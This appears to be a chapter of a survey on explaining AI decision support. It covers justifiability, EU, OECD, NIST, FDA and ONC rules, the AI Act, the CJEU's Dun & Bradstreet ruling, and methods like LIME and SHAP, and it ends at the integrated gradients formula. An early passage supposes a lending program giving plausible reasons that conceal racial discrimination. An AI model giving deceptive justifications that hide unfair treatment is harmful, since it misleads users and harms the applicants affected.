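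A system is transparent if users can see how it reached its output, and its output is justifiable if users can understand why it is correct. Some philosophers argue that users need justifiability and that transparency adds nothing of value once they have it.

Suppose the hospital adds a second program that reads the patient's notes and gives reasons for a home visit: the patient lives alone, has just started a drug that needs close monitoring and missed the last two appointments. The readmission tool used none of these facts, but the nurse can check them, and if they are true, they are good reasons for a visit. The tool's formula shows only that kidney disease and a recent stay produced the score. Models often use factors like these as proxies for what matters, and a user who sees the factors may not know what they are proxies for.

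A program could also write a persuasive argument for a wrong recommendation, or one that conceals unfair treatment. For example, a lender's program could cite a low credit score whenever it turns down a Black applicant while accepting white applicants with the same score. Defenders of justifiability reply that auditors can compare the stated reasons across many applicants. Such an audit would expose the lender's discrimination, but a loan officer who sees one application at a time would not notice it. Defenders also reply that an argument for a wrong answer is more likely to contain a false statement or a bad inference, but the value of this depends on how well users spot errors in fluent text.

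A good justification also leaves the prediction untested. If the patient lives alone and needs monitoring, the nurse has a reason to arrange a visit whether or not the 70% is sound. That reason won't help the nurse decide whether to believe the tool when it next scores a patient whose notes are nearly empty.

### Reasons, counterfactuals and confidence

In *Explainable and Human-Grounded AI for Decision Support Systems*, Dorsch and Moll (2024) propose that systems give users reasons, counterfactuals and confidence. For the patient in the example, the reasons are kidney disease and a recent hospital stay, and the counterfactual is that the risk would be 30% without the recent stay. The confidence is the probability the model assigns to its prediction, here a 70% chance that the patient will return.

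Dorsch and Moll argue that users don't need to learn how a model generates its outputs, since people routinely rely on machines whose workings they do not know. They want the system to give explanations in the forms people already use to justify decisions to each other. They call such a system an "epistemic quasi-partner" because it contributes expertise but lacks a real partner's social responsibility.

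The proposal combines some of what each side wants. The nurse can learn something about how the model works from the reasons and counterfactuals, and can use the confidence figure to judge how far to rely on this prediction. But that figure is only useful if the model is well calibrated, which the nurse can learn only from the track record. The figure also stays at 70% when the kidney diagnosis is a mistake. The stated reason is more helpful then, because the nurse can see which entry to check.

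Dorsch and Moll's standard for judging explanations is more doubtful. They begin with trust calibration, meaning that users follow accurate advice and reject inaccurate advice. But when they compare theories, they focus on whether an explanation makes a system seem trustworthy, which it could do even for a bad system.

### Which grounds do reliabilists ask for?

Freyer and colleagues reviewed the ethical debate about whether decision support in healthcare must be explainable. Their search covered 2016 to 2024 and returned 1,662 results, from which they selected 44 papers that took a position and gave reasons. Of these, 27 opposed a general requirement and 17 supported one. The main arguments on the two sides are often direct replies to each other.

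| Issue | Against a general requirement | For a general requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with medicine | Doctors also use treatments that nobody can fully explain. | Evidence for AI systems is more likely to be confounded, and doctors can give some useful reasons. |
| Accuracy | Less explainable models may perform better. | Nobody has adequately demonstrated this trade-off. |
| Responsibility | Reliable systems or second opinions are enough. | Nobody can properly answer for harm from opaque advice. |
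| Bias | Explanations can make biased advice look justified, so regular audits are necessary. | Explanations help people find biases. |
| Patient consent | Patients need to know the risks and benefits. | Patients and doctors cannot share a decision based on advice they don't understand. |

The count shows how opinion divides among writers on medical ethics, not which side is right. Freyer and colleagues also left out technical and empirical papers that touched on the ethics only briefly. According to thirteen or fourteen of the 44 papers (the review gives both figures), how much explanation is necessary depends on the context, such as the risk of the decision or the lack of an alternative.

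Many opponents of a general requirement still ask for statistical validation and openness about risks, data and intended use. Durán and Formanek likewise expect people to give reasons for calling a method reliable. Under the working definition, they are asking for grounds, mainly the track record. A nurse who is told only that "the tool is reliable" does not have these grounds.

The remaining disagreement is about whether users also need the case evidence and the model's workings. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes the deadlock partly to a lack of empirical data and argues that the answer varies with the tool and its use. For example, the hospital using the readmission tool learns within a month which patients have come back, so it can build up a record that a nurse may reasonably rely on for most patients. Herbert's company learns how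 the people it hired turned out but almost nothing about those it rejected, so Herbert lacks such a record and has to judge the hiring system's reasons.

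## What do principles of trustworthy AI and the law require users to be shown?

Nearly all governments and standards bodies want developers to disclose what an AI system is for and how well it performs. They differ more on whether anyone should also learn why the system produced a particular result, and on whether that should be the user or the person the result affects.

### Three sets of principles

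The European Commission asked 52 experts to write its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). Transparency is one of the guidelines' seven requirements and consists of traceability, explainability and communication.

Traceability means that developers document the data, how they collected and labelled it, the algorithms and the system's individual decisions, so that someone can later find out why a decision was wrong. If the nurse's patient turned out not to have kidney disease, a traceable tool would have recorded that K was 1 when it calculated the 70%. Auditors and engineers are the people most likely to read these records.

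Explainability covers both the technical process and the human choices around it, such as a hospital's decision to allocate home visits by readmission score. When a system significantly affects people's lives, the experts think people should be able to demand a timely explanation suited to their level of knowledge. A patient, a nurse and a regulator could receive different explanations of the same 70% readmission score. Communication means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system and telling its users what it can and cannot do, which may include its accuracy.

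The experts accept that it is not always possible to explain why a model produced a particular output. In those cases they recommend other measures, including traceability, audits and openness about the system's capabilities. They want more explanation where an error would do more harm. For a model as large as Comet, this comes close to the reliabilist position, because records and test results could replace reasons.

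The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. Under the transparency principle, everyone who develops or runs an AI system should give people a general understanding of what it can do and make them aware when they are dealing with one. The rest of the principle concerns people affected by a system, who should be able to understand its output and, if it harms them, challenge it.

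In 2019, the OECD mentioned plain information about the factors and logic behind a prediction only as a basis for challenging it. Under the 2024 revision, this information should help all affected people understand the output, and it should also cover the sources of the data. But the OECD now asks for it only "where feasible and useful", and a bank could argue that explaining a very large model to a loan applicant is neither feasible nor useful.

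*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out four principles for explainable AI systems. A system should give evidence or reasons for its outputs that the people who receive them can understand. The explanation should correctly reflect how the system reached its output. The system should also operate only in the conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its answer.

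If the readmission tool listed the patient's age as a reason for the 70%, a nurse would easily understand the explanation. But the tool doesn't use age, so the explanation would be inaccurate even if the 70% were correct. NIST separates the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the prediction, a distinction the European experts and the OECD don't make clearly. Under the principle about limits, if the entry for last month's stay were blank, the tool should report that it can't give a reliable score instead of treating the blank as a zero.

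### How transparency helps and hinders other principles

None of the three texts is binding, and they present transparency largely as a means to human oversight, accountability and fairness. Human oversight depends on access to some of the grounds for a prediction, because a nurse who sees only a flag can overrule it but has no basis for deciding whether to. Accountability depends on records, and the OECD wants organisations to be able to trace datasets, processes and decisions so that they can analyse an output and answer questions about it. For the European experts, fairness includes being able to contest a decision, which requires knowing who is accountable for it and how they reached it.

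Disclosure can also do harm. If the readmission tool showed the nurse the most similar past patients, it might reveal their medical histories. A lender that published its exact thresholds would show fraudsters which details to fake. Ward staff who knew that a kidney code could add 50 points might be tempted to enter one for a patient they wanted visited.

Companies' most common objection to disclosure is that it would reveal trade secrets. According to the European experts, auditors must be able to assess a system, but its owner need not make its business model and intellectual property public. Under the OECD's explanatory notes, companies are not generally expected to disclose source code either, partly because it would rarely help anyone understand an outcome. Neither text provides a way to resolve the dispute when a company says that even a short explanation would reveal a secret, so an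 affected person needs a law and somebody to enforce it.

### What users receive under the AI Act

The *EU AI Act*, adopted in 2024, turned many of the experts' recommendations into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes recruitment and credit scoring. It can also qualify because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an independent safety assessment under the product laws in Annex I.

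A system stays on the list of high-risk uses even if a person makes the final decision. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, describes draft guidelines from the European Commission under which only the system's intended purpose determines whether it falls under Annex III. Herbert's hiring system would therefore be high-risk even though he chooses whom to hire. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that does only a narrow or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile people don't qualify, so the exemption would rarely help companies that sell applicant-scoring software.

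Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the company that develops a system (the provider) to make it transparent enough for the organisation that uses it (the deployer) to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups and the input data it needs. They must also describe any features that help to explain an output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 does not clearly require a reason for each prediction.

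In the readmission example the deployer is the hospital, so the instructions could stay in its IT department without reaching the nurse. Article 14 matters more to the nurse because it concerns the people who oversee the system. They must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A separate article requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

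A hospital's duty to teach its other staff about AI has become weaker. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" as far as they could. According to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, they now only have to support its development and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

### What affected persons receive, and from when

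Article 86 gives the person whom a decision is about a right to an explanation. The right applies when a deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The article excludes systems for critical infrastructure such as power and water supply.

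The duty to explain a decision falls on the deployer, who may know little about how the system works. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes that providers include "explanation cards" in their Article 13 information. Deployers could use the cards to write explanations for affected persons. If deployers lack this kind of information, a loan officer who has only a score would have to explain a decision without knowing its grounds.

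Article 86 would cover April, the applicant whom Herbert's system ranked too low, because recruitment is in Annex III. It might not cover the patient in the readmission example, because it does not apply to a tool that is high-risk only as a medical device. The patient would need to show that the tool also falls under an Annex III heading, for example because a public authority uses it to assess who is eligible for healthcare services.

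The EU has since postponed most of the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set new starting dates of 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators' reasons included delays in setting up national authorities and in writing the technical standards that would tell providers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that one standard, on quality management, had appeared that month and that the rest were still in development. Providers therefore have no official standard yet for how transparent their systems must be.

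The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 13 and 14. Article 86 is in a later chapter and has applied since the general starting date of 2 August 2026. It may still have little effect for now, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and a lender could argue that no system is legally high-risk yet. A rejected applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that the legislators could have postponed Article 86 but did not.

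The lender can also point out that the amended Act applies to operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before the new dates only if the design changes significantly afterwards. Read literally, this rule also exempts the users of most existing systems from Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The rules may also become narrower for medical devices. The amendment lets the Commission limit several duties, including those in Articles 13 and 14, where the law on a product already gives equivalent or better protection. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this covers, so a hospital can't yet know exactly which duties the maker of a readmission tool will have to meet.

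### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people in the EU a right to an explanation of some decisions. When a decision about them is fully automated, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

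The case began when a mobile phone operator refused to give a customer, called CK in the judgment, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more.

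The agency had told CK her score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score indicated that her credit standing was very good, although she had lost the contract because of an assessment that indicated the opposite. In 2019 an Austrian court ruled that the agency had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused. CK then sued the city.

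The Vienna court asked an expert what the agency should disclose. The expert's list included CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The court then asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR requires.

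The CJEU held that CK had a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency actually applied to her data. A company must give such an explanation even when the calculation is complex. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because CK could not be expected to understand the result from either.

Under the working definition given earlier, the formula would give CK access to the model's workings without enabling her to understand them. The readmission formula is simple enough that some patients could use it, but even a complete list of Comet's billion parameters would plainly fail the Court's test.

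The Court suggested that the Vienna court might find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far a change in her personal data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and software can compute one by changing the inputs until the result changes. For example, CK might learn that she would have got the contract if she had lived at a different address. She could then check whether the agency had the right address, and ask whether it was fair to use her address at all.

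The judges said only that a court "could" accept such an explanation, so they did not make it compulsory. A statement about the address also would not tell CK how much her age or sex had counted, nor would it let her check whether the agency had described its method truthfully.

This last problem arose in CK's case, because the agency's account contradicted its own assessment. The Court required the agency to explain the difference between the two results, and the words "actually applied" mean that it cannot offer a plausible account of some other calculation. However, the Court did not adopt the expert's list, which would have let CK check the explanation against other people's scores. She can demand a copy of her own data and have any errors corrected, but she largely depends on an authority or a court to check that the explanation is accurate.

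The CJEU gave authorities and courts a similar role in disputes about trade secrets. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person may see. The CJEU found an Austrian law incompatible with the GDPR because it fixed the outcome in advance, normally denying access whenever access would compromise a trade secret. The agency may still be able to keep its exact formula from CK, but it can't decide alone what is secret.

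The ruling covers fully automated decisions, so it may not help someone whose application was considered by a loan officer using a score. In an earlier case, decided in 2023 and involving the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An applicant may therefore have a right to an explanation under the GDPR if the loan officer approves whatever the score suggests. If the officer actually weighs the case, the applicant has to rely on Article 86 of the AI Act, which also covers decisions people make based on a system's output. As *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* points out, Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already give the person this right.

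### US clinical software and independent review

US law gives developers of clinical software a reason to show users the grounds for its recommendations. Since 2016, decision support software that meets four criteria has not counted as a medical device, so the FDA's device rules do not apply to it. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with ordinary medical information, and it must support health professionals' decisions without directing them. Finally, it must be intended to let those professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about a patient.

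The FDA's guidance of 29 January 2026 explains how a developer can meet this last criterion. The guidance is not binding, and developers may enable an independent review in other ways. The table applies its recommendations to the readmission tool, whose screen currently shows only 70% and a flag.

| What the FDA recommends showing | What the nurse would see |
|---|---|
| The purpose, the intended users and the intended patients | The tool helps discharge nurses choose which adult patients should get a home visit. |
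| The inputs, how to obtain them, why they matter and what quality they need | K requires a confirmed diagnosis of kidney disease. R requires an overnight stay, so an outpatient appointment does not count. |
| The general method, in plain language | A statistical model fitted to past patients adds points for each fact and extra points for having both. |
| The data behind the method | The list names the hospitals, years and patient groups, and states whether planned returns count as readmissions. |
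| The results of validation studies | The results include calibration and AUC, with separate figures for groups in which the tool does badly or was never tested. |
| Information about this patient, including missing or unexpected values | K is 1 and R is 1, with the date of the stay. A blank entry produces a warning. |

With this information, the nurse could find the mistaken kidney code and the outpatient appointment recorded as a stay. The FDA also warns against overloading users. It recommends showing the information that matters most for the decision first and providing further details on request. It also says some developers may need to test whether users understand the display.

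The recommendations apply even if the software is complex or proprietary. For a model like Comet, the developer could describe the general approach without listing any parameters. But a general description may not be enough. One of the FDA's examples is software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites and reported a summary of its performance. It still fails the fourth criterion because clinicians can't tell exactly which information from the record it considers, how the training and test cases were distributed across sites and patient groups, or which variables most influenced its recommendation.

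The FDA therefore does not accept a good overall record in place of the case evidence and some account of how the model works. It is less strict about whether that account is correct. The guidance mentions usability tests, but no test of whether the variables shown on the screen are the ones that influenced the model.

Software for urgent decisions can't meet the criterion, no matter how much information it displays. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, requires action within minutes, and the FDA thinks a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of the alarm first. The agency also expects automation bias to increase under time pressure, so clinicians may follow a wrong alarm or fail to act because no alarm has sounded.

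The readmission tool is probably not urgent in this sense, although the examples in the guidance are mixed. Software that predicts hospitalisation for heart failure from daily readings of heart rate, blood pressure and oxygen is a device, partly because it supports time-critical decisions. So is software that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for software that estimates the risk of death 90 days or a year after a lung transplant, if it meets the other conditions.

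The FDA gives no cut-off in days. A 30-day risk that a nurse uses once, to plan a home visit, seems closer to the transplant example. But software that gives one specific output, such as a flag for a visit, normally fails the third criterion. The FDA says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets all the other criteria. The hospital would have to rely on this concession for its tool.

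The FDA looks at the developer's intended use, so conditions on a particular ward don't change the tool's status. A nurse with ten patients to discharge before noon may have no more time to review a score than a doctor has to review a sepsis alarm, but the tool could still qualify because the developer expects its users to have enough time.

Software that fails the fourth criterion is still legal, but it counts as a device, so its developer may have to show the FDA that it is safe and effective before selling it. US law in effect lets a regulator's review replace the user's, which is a practical version of reliabilism. EU law does not allow this substitution. Under the AI Act, a provider can sell a high-risk system only if users can oversee it and the Act's other conditions are met.

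### The US rule on source attributes

A different US rule, issued in January 2024 by the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), covers the software that hospitals use to keep patient records. Since the start of 2025, ONC-certified software has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" of any predictive tool that the software company supplies with it. These describe in plain language the tool's purpose, its intended users and patients, its training data and inputs, its accuracy and fairness in tests, and its update schedule.

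The rule could reach many hospitals, since most of those with predictive models get some from the company that sells their records software. But many hospitals also build their own models, and for those the software only has to provide a place for the hospital to enter the information. The company may also mark some entries as unavailable, including the results of tests on data from elsewhere, which hospitals unlike the test site would need most.

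The software only has to show the attributes to a "limited set of identified users", so a hospital could choose its informatics staff and leave out the nurses. The attributes also describe the tool in general, so a nurse who could read all 31 would learn that the tool takes kidney disease into account, but not that it has recorded kidney disease for this patient.

In December 2025, ONC proposed removing the rule's source attributes as part of HTI-5, a larger deregulation package. Companies would no longer have to provide this information to keep their certification. The FDA's fourth criterion would still give developers a reason to provide it, but only if they wanted to avoid having their software treated as a device.

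### Which grounds each text asks for

| Text | Who receives the information | Case evidence | Model's workings | Track record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU expert group, 2019 | Users, affected persons and auditors | Traceable records | An explanation where possible | Capabilities and limits, possibly accuracy |
| OECD, 2024 | Mainly affected persons | Sources of data, where feasible and useful | Factors and logic, where feasible and useful | General capabilities and limits |
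| NIST, 2021 | Whoever the explanation is for | Evidence for the output | Reasons that match the system's process | Conditions in which the system is reliable |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Deployers and the people who oversee the system | What input data the system needs | Help with interpreting outputs | Accuracy, risks and limits |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected persons | Main elements of the decision | The system's role in the decision | Not mentioned |
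| GDPR, as the CJEU reads it | Affected persons | Which personal data the company used | How it used them, in simple terms | Not mentioned |
| FDA, fourth criterion | Health professionals | The patient's inputs and any gaps | General method and key variables | Data and validation results |
| ONC source attributes | Selected users of records software | Types of input only | General description | Test results, where available |

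The legal rules for users mostly require disclosure of the tool's track record, while those for affected persons require the grounds for the individual decision. This partly suits their needs, since a nurse uses the tool every day and a rejected applicant wants to contest one decision. But only the FDA's list clearly includes the patient's own input data, which the nurse needs to catch an error such as the mistaken diagnosis.

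Affected persons have the opposite problem. CK might learn from the credit agency that her address counted against her, but neither the GDPR, as the Court interpreted it, nor Article 86 clearly entitles her to know whether people at such addresses fail to pay their phone bills more often than others.

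## How are the grounds of a single prediction worked out after the fact?

When a model is too large to read, developers usually rely on post hoc explanations, which a separate procedure computes after the prediction. Many of these procedures alter the input, run the model again and compare the results, so nobody has to read the model itself.

The readmission formula doesn't need such a procedure, but it makes a good test case because anyone can check the answers by hand. The most obvious way to measure how much each fact matters is to remove it and recalculate. For the patient at 70%, the risk falls to 20% without kidney disease and to 30% without the recent stay, so kidney disease seems to account for 50 points and the stay for 40.

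These figures add up to 90, which is more than the entire risk. Removing either condition also removes the 30 points for the combination, so the two calculations count those points twice. Each figure still correctly shows how far the score would fall if that entry turned out to be wrong, which is useful to a nurse checking the chart. But the two figures cannot both be shares of one total. Feature attribution methods, which score each input's contribution, differ largely in how they divide such joint effects.

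### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. LIME imitates a complex model with a simple one that only has to match it near a single case. It makes many altered copies of the case, each with some of the facts removed, and runs the complex model on each one. It then fits a linear model to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. This model adds up one number per fact, and those numbers are the explanation.

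Formally, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g), where L = Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]².

Here *f* is the original model and the sum runs over the altered copies *z*. The weight π(z) is smaller for copies less like the original input, and Ω(g) penalizes complexity in the explanation. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit how many facts the explanation may mention.

Suppose LIME's sample contains the four possible readmission patients equally often, with risks of 70, 30, 20 and 10. If all four have the same weight, the best linear model gives kidney disease 35 points and the recent stay 25. If each removed condition halves a copy's weight, the points become 40 and 30. If each removed condition cuts the weight to a tenth, they are about 47 and 37, close to the 50 and 40 from removing one fact at a time. These differences come only from the size of the neighbourhood,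 since the readmission formula stays the same. A nurse who sees "kidney disease: 40" cannot tell which size the developer chose.

The fit is also imperfect. With equal weights, the linear model predicts 62.5% for the patient, not 70%, because adding two separate effects cannot reproduce an effect that needs both conditions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear explanation may fail where the original model is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring the misfit on the altered copies and showing it to the user. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines other sources of uncertainty in LIME, including the random choice of copies.

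LIME can still reveal faults that don't show up in test results. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. The program was right on 94% of the posts held back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The test posts had the same pattern, so the program could score well on them and might still fail on posts from elsewhere.

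### Shapley values

The most widely used attributions are based on game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute more together than separately. Researchers apply it to a prediction by treating the facts about the case as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

The calculation starts from a reference case and adds the patient's facts one at a time. Here the reference case is a patient with neither kidney disease nor a recent stay, whose risk is 10%. If kidney disease comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 30%, and the recent stay then raises it to 70%. If the stay comes first, it raises the risk from 10% to 20%, and kidney disease then raises it to 70%. Kidney disease therefore adds 20 points in one order and 50 in the other, for an average of 35. The stay adds 40 and 10, for an average of 25. These averages are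 the Shapley values, and they sum to 60 points, the gap between 10% and 70%.

With *d* facts in the set *N*, the Shapley value of fact *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set *S* of facts that does not include *i*, and v(S) is the model's output when only the facts in *S* are known. The second bracket is the change in output when *i* is added to that set. The first bracket is the weight given to that change, equal to the share of all possible orders of the facts in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*. With two facts, each weight is one half.

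Shapley proved that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Players who contribute equally to every team must get equal shares, and a player who never contributes must get nothing. A player's share in two games combined must be the sum of their shares in each. Removing one fact at a time breaks the first condition, since the shares added up to 90 points when the total was 60.

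Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought several existing attribution methods, including LIME, into one framework called SHAP. They showed that a LIME-style regression produces Shapley values if the weights follow a particular formula. The formula gives infinite weight to the reference case and the patient, so the linear model must match both exactly. In the example, it must start at 10 and end at 70, and the best fit under that restriction again gives 35 and 25.

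### Compared with whom?

The reference case can also be a sample of other patients, which is what SHAP software usually uses, and this changes the answer. Suppose that half of all patients have kidney disease and half had a recent stay, independently of each other. The average of the four risks is then 32.5%. The average risk is 50% among patients with kidney disease and 45% among those with a recent stay. Kidney disease adds 17.5 points if it comes first (from 32.5 to 50) and 25 if it comes second (from 45 to 70), which averages 21.25. The same calculation gives 16.25 points for the recent stay. Together they add 37.5 points, the difference between the average risk of 32.5% and this patient's 70%.

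A developer could also compare the patient with someone who has kidney disease but had no recent hospital stay. Because both patients have kidney disease, the disease gets zero points and the hospital stay gets all 40.

| Question about the patient's 70% | Kidney disease | Recent stay | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far would the risk fall without this one condition? | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| What separates the patient from one with neither condition (10%)? | 35 | 25 | 60 |
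| What separates the patient from the average patient (32.5%)? | 21.25 | 16.25 | 37.5 |
| What separates the patient from a kidney patient with no recent stay (30%)? | 0 | 40 | 40 |

All the rows can describe the same formula correctly because each uses a different comparison. A nurse who suspects a mistaken entry needs the top row. The row about the average patient is more useful for explaining why this patient is on the list for a home visit when most others are not. If a screen shows "kidney disease: +35" without naming the comparison, the nurse has to guess what the number means.

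*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) traces many disagreements between attribution methods to unstated choices like these. It cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means that both rank the inputs in the same order. The paper concludes that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report the reference case along with the scores.

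### When the facts go together

Facts about real patients are rarely independent, so it is unclear what it means to withhold one of them from the model. Suppose the record also shows whether the patient attends the kidney clinic, which all kidney patients do and nobody else does. The readmission formula does not use this entry.

*Interventional* Shapley values fill in an unknown fact by drawing it from the whole patient population, whatever else is known about the patient. Clinic attendance then gets zero, while kidney disease and the recent stay keep their 21.25 and 16.25. *Conditional* Shapley values draw the unknown fact only from patients who match on the known ones. Clinic attendance then indicates that the patient has kidney disease, so it gets credit for raising the expected risk. The values become 10 for clinic attendance, 10 for kidney disease and 17.5 for the recent stay, which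 now looks like the most important fact even though the formula has not changed.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) states the dilemma in its title, and researchers have taken both sides. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend interventional values for almost every purpose because conditional ones confuse association with causation. Aas and colleagues object that the interventional calculation tests the model on combinations that never occur, such as a clinic patient with healthy kidneys. A complex model may make strange predictions for such patients because its developers had no data on them.

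For checking a chart, the interventional values seem better. If the nurse corrected the clinic entry, the score would stay at 70%, so an explanation that gives that entry 10 points would direct attention to the wrong part of the chart. But there is no settled convention. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the SHAP software uses the interventional version by default, partly because the conditional one is hard to estimate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard.

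### What SHAP costs and how much it varies

An exact Shapley calculation considers every combination of facts, and the number of combinations doubles with each added fact. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that the problem is NP-hard in general, so researchers don't expect to find a fast method that works for every model. TreeSHAP is a fast exact method for models made of decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. For other models, programs usually estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

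The estimates can differ from one run to the next. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, give the example of Alice, whose loan application a model has rejected with high confidence. One run lists the size of the loan, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the main reasons. A second run, with the same model and application, lists her savings, her current account and her credit history. If the bank gives Alice only the first list, she may not think to check whether its record of her savings is correct.

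Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times per case on four datasets on credit, income and diabetes, with 100 past cases as the comparison group. The top-ranked inputs often changed between runs, even when the model was very confident. A larger comparison group makes the results more stable but takes longer. With 100 comparison cases and up to 1,024 combinations, one run for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a single graphics processor, or nearly ten seconds per borrower. Summarising the comparison group as a few typical cases also made the results more stable, but they could differ sharply from results based on the whole group.

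Researchers are still looking for better ways to estimate Shapley values. *Verified SHAP* (2026) computes ranges that provably contain a neural network's exact Shapley values, so a developer can tell how far off an estimate might be. *ShapleyOG* (2026) reports the errors of its new estimator on problems with 13 to 111 inputs. Comet can take thousands of coded events as input, so a developer would probably have to group them, for example into diagnoses and medicines, before calculating each group's share of the prediction. The choice of groups would also affect the explanation.

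### SHAP in hospital models

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) calls Shapley values the de facto standard for data in tables, and several recent hospital models use them. *Machine learning-based prediction model for 30-day readmission risk in elderly patients* presents a "waterfall" chart for one high-risk patient with diabetes and heart failure. The chart starts at the model's average output, adds or subtracts a bar for each input, and ends at the patient's predicted risk. A similar chart for the invented patient would start at 32.5, rise by 21.25 and 16.25, and end at 70.

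Explanations of one patient's prediction are less common than rankings of inputs across all patients. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction*, a review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported some method of explanation, most often SHAP. Most used it for a general ranking, which might show that age usually matters a lot but not whether it mattered for a particular patient. Many developers use no method of explanation. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* reviewed 169 studies of kidney disease models, and only 16 reported one.

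*A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction* says that SHAP displays may become more common on wards because many records systems can now show an explanation next to a risk score. It warns that clinicians may mistake a SHAP value, which measures only how an entry affects the score, for the effect of a condition on the patient. It also warns that when two inputs are strongly correlated, credit may shift between them from one patient to the next or after the developers retrain the model.

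### Gradients and heat maps

Removing facts one by one is impractical for an X-ray with hundreds of thousands of pixels. If the model is a neural network, a program can instead calculate the gradient, which is how much the output changes when an input changes slightly, relative to the size of that change. One pass backwards through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. A saliency map colours each pixel by the size of its gradient, so the bright areas are where a small change would alter the prediction most.

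Gradients can miss an input that has already had its full effect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as an input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. If the input is 2, the gradient is zero, even though the input is the only reason the output is 1. Similarly, a blood test result might be so abnormal that a slightly higher value would not change the predicted risk, and a gradient-based saliency method would then attribute none of the risk to that result.

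Their remedy, integrated gradients, moves gradually from a baseline input *x′* to the actual input *x* and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

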